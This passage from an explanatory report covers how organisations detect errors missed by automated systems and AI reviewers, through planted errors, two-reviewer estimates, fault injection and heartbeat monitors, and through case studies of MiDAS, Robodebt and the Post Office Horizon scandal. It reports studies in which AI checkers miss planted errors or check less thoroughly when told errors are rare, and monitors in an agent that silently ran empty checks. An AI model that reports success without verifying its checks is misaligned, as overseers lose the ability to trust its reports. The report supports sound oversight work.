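Regular seeding can also show when reviewers tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of TIP data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, by only about 2% at first and then more steeply. But field evidence on tiring is scarce and mixed. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* cites a test that mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 radar operators.

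### Seeded errors in AI output

Recent studies have planted errors to test people and models that review AI output or do similar checking. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had replaced some of the ratings with wrong ones. The reviewers knew the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors. They caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings.

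Reviewers caught 29% of ratings that were wrong by two points on a five-point scale and 55% of those wrong by four. An organisation that planted only four-point errors would therefore underestimate the number of real errors if those were off by two points. If its reviewers found 29 real errors, it would assume they had caught 55% of the total and estimate that there were 53, when there were 100.

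The difficulty of a planted error is hard to judge in advance. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers, but AI reviewers found the first set too easily to make a useful test. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. Of the 100 final errors, the best AI reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. For example, no reviewer pointed out that one paper lacked a statement that its authors had reported all their measures.

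Seeding can reveal such a blind spot, but it can't be used to estimate how many real errors fall within it. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of one kind, multiplying the number of real ones they find by ten gives a rough total. If they catch none, they also find no real errors of that kind, so there is no count to scale up. An organisation also learns nothing from seeding about kinds of error it never thought to plant.

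Planted errors can also be less serious than intended. *RadMatch* (2026), a test of methods for grading radiology reports, planted only errors that were meant to matter clinically. Radiologists who didn't know this judged 71% of the invented findings to be insignificant. A high catch rate on errors like these would be weak evidence that a reviewer catches the ones that could hurt a patient.

The share of errors caught also depends on which AI reviewer is used. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of different severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the open-weight models caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones.

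The error rate given in a model's instructions can also affect how thoroughly it checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model that checked figures in financial briefs by looking them up in company accounts. When the model was told that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true share was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. The insurer should therefore test a model judge with the instructions it uses daily. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends comparing a neutral request with an explicit request to look for errors, which would show how much the wording matters.

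Planting errors in real documents measures how many of them a checker catches, but not how often it raises false alarms, because its other flags may point to genuine mistakes that nobody knew about. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured the two separately. It planted 90 mistakes in research papers to see how many its AI checker would catch, and it checked by hand what the AI had flagged in 60 published papers.

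### Keeping planted errors from taking effect

A TIP weapon exists only on the screen, so it can't be left in a bag by mistake, as a real test item can. In January 2010, Slovak border police hid real explosives in a passenger's luggage to test sniffer dogs. A dog found them, but its handler removed only one of the two batches before he was called away to another job, according to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*. He forgot the second, and the passenger unknowingly flew to Dublin with it. The Irish authorities learned of the mistake three days later, and police held the man for several hours, as HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane* reported.

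The dog passed the test, and the harm came from relying on one person to remember the clean-up. The insurer should keep a list of seeded refusals where clerks can't see it, and the program that sends letters should block everything on it. The program should also count the seeds going in and coming out, and hold the whole batch if the counts differ. Using copies of claims under fictional names adds protection, as long as the names don't reveal the test.

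### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they missed without planting any. Both check the same claims separately, and someone confirms the errors and counts how many appear on both lists:

**total errors = (found by A × found by B) / found by both**

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors, reviewer B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. B found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B is just as likely to catch the errors that A missed, then B's 30 are also 60% of all the errors, so the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, which leaves about 4 that both missed. Even if the method's assumptions hold, that number is uncertain and could plausibly be from 1 to 13.

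Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. The method works only if being caught once doesn't affect an animal's chance of being caught again. With reviewers, an error that is easy for A to find is usually easy for B to find too, so their lists overlap more than they would if the two found errors independently, and the estimate of total errors is too low.

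| Situation | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch errors independently | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 | 50 |
| The same, plus 20 errors that neither can see | 40 | 30 | 24 | 50 | 70 |
| 50 easy errors (each reviewer catches 90%) and 50 hard ones (each catches 30%) | 60 | 60 | 45 | 80 | 100 |

The second row shows what would happen if both clerks consulted the outdated policy table. They would both accept 20 wrong refusals, and their counts would not change. In the third row, the reviewers find 75 errors between them and appear to have missed only 5, but they have missed 25.

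The estimate is also too low if B can see A's notes. It is too high if the reviewers divide the work, for example if A mostly checks dates and B mostly checks amounts, because their lists then barely overlap even if together they find nearly everything. Unlike seeding, this method uses real errors, so it doesn't depend on making planted errors realistic. But it can't count errors that neither reviewer is able to spot, so the insurer should also plant some errors of the kinds it suspects both would miss.

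### Breaking the system on purpose

Engineers can test an automatic monitor by deliberately causing the problem it is supposed to detect, a method known as fault injection. Suppose the insurer has a rule that no policy listed as lapsed should have a payment this month. To test the monitor, an engineer creates a fictional policy, marks it as lapsed and records a payment. The test is complete only when the person on duty confirms receiving the alarm, because the rule might work but send its warning to an address nobody checks.

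In the personal-assistant agent that Wu studied, a deliberate violation raised no alarm, which revealed that 67 checks had been running empty code for months. These checks belonged to 21 rules, and the system had 827 checks by the end of the study. Similar tests revealed checks that searched the code for a phrase and always found it, because the check itself contained the phrase.

Wu now requires a test of this kind for every new check. A larger exercise simulated 16 failures, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected blind spots. The system missed some at first and caught all 16 after Wu added more checks.

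A check that works today can stop working after an update, so engineers need to repeat the tests. With monthly tests, a check that breaks at a random time goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average. Model judges need retesting too. Gan and Gan suggest giving an automatic checker new cases with known answers, drawn from current work, because a falling score can show that the work has moved beyond what the checker handles well.

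### Watching the monitor

A monitor that has crashed can't report its own failure. In Wu's agent, a monitoring program crashed on invalid characters, and a quirk of the operating system's command shell had disabled the alarm that should have reported the crash. The monitor stayed down for seven days because nothing else was checking that it was running.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends regularly while it is working. Wu's monitor now updates a file each time it runs, and an independent program checks the file's age. For a monitor that runs hourly, a program that checks every ten minutes and raises an alarm when the file is more than two hours old should detect a crash within about two hours and ten minutes.

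A heartbeat shows only that the program ran. The program with the 67 empty checks could have sent one every day. A stricter version gives the monitor a known fault on each run and sends the heartbeat only if the monitor detects it.

The alarm also has to use a channel that the failure can't block. The gateway, the program that carries messages for Wu's agent, was once down for nine hours, and three safeguards failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. Another program detected the problem but only wrote a warning in a log, and a restart program reported success without checking whether the gateway was working. Alerts about the gateway now use a separate channel. The insurer would have the same weakness if its claims server sent its own alarm emails, because a crash would stop the emails too.

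The program that checks the heartbeat can also fail. To catch this, two monitors on separate machines can check each other, or an outside service can call an engineer when an expected message doesn't arrive. The call is safer than asking someone to notice a missing daily email, since people soon stop reading emails that never report a problem.

People who have to take over when a monitor fails may be out of practice. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automatic checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first failed, because its staff had stopped practising. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the insurer could measure its own catch rate without the automatic checks by switching them off and giving clerks seeded errors.

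## Finding failures through outcomes, complaints and outside audits

Planted errors and sabotage tests can't reveal a fault that nobody inside the organisation thought to test for, but the people it harms may notice it. For example, a claimant knows she renewed her policy even if the insurer's table lists it as lapsed. Later events can also expose errors, which is why breast-screening programmes count the cancers that appear between screenings.

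### What makes a complaint useful

The insurer's refusal letter has to give a reason, such as "your policy lapsed on 1 March", so the claimant can see the mistake. It should also tell her that software made the decision, because otherwise she may assume a clerk read her file. She also needs a way to object before the deadline, and someone with the power to look at her bank statement and overturn the refusal.

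That settles one claim, but the table entry stays wrong until someone counts the successful appeals and looks for what they have in common. Suppose the outdated code causes ten wrong refusals a month and three of those claimants appeal and win. Their appeals would hardly show in the monthly total, but they would stand out in a count by policy code, because most codes have no successful appeals.

Appeal totals can also mislead. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,700 claims a month, 100 of them wrongly, and 30% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, compared with 2% of the others. The insurer receives 62 appeals and loses 30 of them, or 48%. The true error rate among refusals is about 6%, and the appeals reveal fewer than a third of the errors. If the insurer made its appeal form harder to find and half as many people in each group appealed, it would lose 15 of 31 appeals, which is still 48%.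 A manager who saw only the drop in appeals might think the software had improved.

### Michigan's MiDAS

On 1 October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a system that could accuse people of benefit fraud, find them guilty and start collecting money from them without a human decision. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked. MiDAS flagged anyone whose employer had reported wages in a quarter when the person also drew benefits. If the employer gave no weekly figures, the system spread the wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have earned $500 in each of those eight weeks.

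MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, and if no reply came within 10 or 14 days, it recorded deliberate fraud. Many people never saw the questions. The system looked back six years, posted notices to online accounts people no longer used, and kept sending letters to addresses where earlier mail had been returned. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes one claimant, Teddy Broe, who missed the notices because he no longer received benefits and had no reason to log in. The state seized his tax refunds before it accepted that he was right.

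The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. A contractor had recommended automation partly because the agency's staff thought fraud findings were too harsh and were reluctant to make them. The new system removed that reluctance, which had been a check on wrong accusations.

Claimants' lawyers and advocates raised the alarm. Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that he had noticed a surge in fraud cases around the time MiDAS arrived. The agency could have seen a warning in its backlog of appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016). But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency defended MiDAS even against internal warnings. Claimants sued that April, and the agency stopped the automatic fraud decisions in August, 22 months after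 they began.

The agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from those months. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results, and the last column is derived from them.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
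| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

These figures are lower than the well-known 93% error rate for MiDAS, which Carr (2024) gives in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. That rate came from an early review of only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Over the whole review, the agency reversed about 70% of cases. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat, so the accusation and the penalty were wrong. It is also unclear how many cases the computer decided alone. The share is 64% in the table, but about 15% in an agency estimate cited in the court record.

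Investigators did not solve the problem, partly because they followed the same rules as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), issued halfway through the review of cases that staff had handled, attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged wages. Averaging was the agency's normal practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so a reviewer who checked a case against the agency's own rules would have approved the averaging.

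Appeals had settled only 4,955 fraud cases, so even if every appeal had succeeded, they would have exposed about a tenth of the wrong findings. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The group was small because, according to the State of Michigan (2022), the state's Supreme Court had limited it to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015.

### Australia's Robodebt

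Australia's welfare agency used to compare people's declared income with their tax records, and officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact dates. In 2015 the government began to replace these checks with a largely automatic process. A Royal Commission later investigated the new process, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the commission's overview.

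The new process took the income an employer had reported, often for a whole year, and divided it equally among fortnights, much as MiDAS did with weeks, although the law based benefits on what a person had actually earned each fortnight. Recipients had to disprove the average with records up to five years old, but the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The agency left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters to push people online. People who did not respond were given a debt, and in earlier pilots only about 40% had made contact at all.

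In September 2016 the agency began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people.

People quickly noticed the wrong debts. By December 2016 newspapers were reporting many of them, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister to explain why averaging caused them. The government's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The scheme still ran until November 2019 because nobody with the power to stop it acted on these reports and warnings.

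The tribunal that heard appeals had also begun to question averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, issued the first of five rulings that Robodebt was unlawful, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The government cancelled the debts in such cases but did not change the scheme or appeal. An appeal would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times explains, so not appealing kept the problem out of public view.

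Nobody was counting the losses either. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the appeals branch told the commission she had not read a key ruling and that reading all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year was impossible. That is a fair point, but staff could still have counted the losses. If a clerk had recorded a one-word reason for each one, "averaging" would have appeared repeatedly.

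In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. The court approved up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of a 2021 settlement of about A$112 million.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommended that agencies report quarterly to their senior executives on the cases they settle and how often the tribunal overturns their decisions. This would make a pattern harder to miss, but an agency can still disagree with the tribunal. In October 2024 the social services department announced that it would recalculate another set of debts using its own reading of the law rather than the tribunal's. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt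 Royal Commission* that the reforms since Robodebt protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. They couldn't see the full records they needed to check a figure, and the system had no button for disputing one. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, phoned the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000, which doubled when she followed the helpline's instructions.

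In 2015, a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, pressed "enter" several times when her screen seemed stuck. Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash transfer four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found that the same bug had affected dozens of branches over five years.

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on computer records to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, on the Law Commission's advice, as the Post Office was introducing Horizon in its branches.

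A subpostmaster who blamed Horizon therefore needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the logs and the lists of known bugs. Without those records, defendants couldn't explain the shortfalls to the court. Some subpostmasters had signed off accounts they knew didn't balance so that they could open the next day, and the Post Office charged them with false accounting. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge.

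Each guilty plea seemed to confirm that Horizon was right. Repayments had the same effect, because the accounts balanced again when a subpostmaster used savings to cover an imaginary loss. Bajaj uses Horizon as an example of evaluation blindness because auditors treated the system's output as the truth.

The Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 subpostmasters. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, had complained about the Horizon accounting system since 2000, but helpline staff handled each report separately and told many callers that nobody else had the problem. Computer Weekly published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009, and in 2013 outside accountants hired by the Post Office reported faults in the system. The decisive evidence came only when 555 people sued together and a judge could order the Post Office and Fujitsu to hand over documents. In December 2019 the High Court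 ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had caused them many times.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, finding that the Post Office had in effect made defendants prove that no loss had occurred. Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in May 2024. In July 2025 the public inquiry concluded in its first report that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors.

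After all these rulings, the presumption was still the law in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. Simply bringing back section 69 would be awkward, because prosecutors might have to prove that a phone had stored a text message correctly. The ministry suggested separating evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from evidence that a device merely records.

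### Errors that never produce a complaint

Few people complain about a mistake in their favour. If an insurer pays a claim twice, the claimant may not notice or may keep quiet. Michigan's unemployment agency made errors in claimants' favour as well as against them. *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (Saliby, 2023) reported that state auditors had found more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including some in the names of prisoners. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told the auditors that MiDAS was not programmed to judge fraud on certain pandemic claims. An agency that learned of its errors only through appeals would find only those that hurt claimants, and might loosen its rules too far.

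Many people who lose out don't complain. They may not understand the decision, lack the time or money to fight it, or assume the computer is right. Many don't come forward even when compensation is offered. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered for the new Robodebt payments, fewer than a third of those with unlawful debts. People who complain also tend to differ from those who don't, so an error that mostly affects people with poor English or no internet access may produce few complaints relative to the harm it does.

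Outcomes give a misleading measure of a model's accuracy when people act on its predictions. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent it in 40. The hospital will record only 20 cases, so the alerts will seem to be right 20% of the time instead of 60%. If engineers retrain the model on those records, it will learn to rate patients like those 40 as low-risk. A fraud team can let a few suspicious payments through to see which are fraudulent, but a hospital can't withhold antibiotics to test a model. It can get a better estimate by first running the model in shadow mode, recording the alerts without showing them to doctors.

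### Legal duties to keep looking

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used to decide who gets public benefits, to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for the most widespread cases. Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make decisions about people must tell those people, who can ask for an explanation.

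An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties, to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it might not cover a new system like MiDAS, Robodebt or Horizon.

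The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices, with or without AI, to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. They have no general duty to keep measuring an AI device's accuracy after it is sold. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA encouraged makers to include a monitoring plan when they apply for approval. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, and said the questions were not new requirements.

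Incident reports reveal little about silent failures, because the reporting deadline starts only when someone notices the failure. If a sepsis model gives no alert and the patient dies, the doctors may attribute the death to sepsis and see no malfunction to report. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's reports on roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging whether the devices were safe and effective.

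Reporting duties can also penalise the organisations that search hardest for errors. Suppose two insurers each wrongly refuse 100 claims a month and learn of 30 through appeals. If one also rechecks 300 random refusals and finds about 12 more errors, it would look worse in public figures, even though both wrongly refused the same number of claims.

The EU's monitoring duty partly answers this objection, because it makes providers look for problems before anyone reports them. But providers write their own monitoring plans, and Michigan's agency and the Post Office both trusted their systems. Supporters of outside audits want someone else to choose and examine the cases. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and the government agreed to do so, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated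 decision-making laws* reported.

A very small audit could have exposed a system as bad as MiDAS. If 85% of its computer-made findings were wrong, an auditor who investigated ten at random would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least five wrong ones. The auditor would have needed each person's actual weekly wages, though, because checking the files against the agency's averages would not have revealed the errors.

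The US Department of Labor already requires states to investigate random samples of paid and denied unemployment claims every week. Michigan was under this requirement throughout the MiDAS period, but the requirement didn't stop the false accusations. A sampling rule therefore has to cover penalties and old debts as well as new claims. The results also have to come quickly. Michigan's auditors published their main report on MiDAS in 2016, months after the agency had stopped the automatic decisions.
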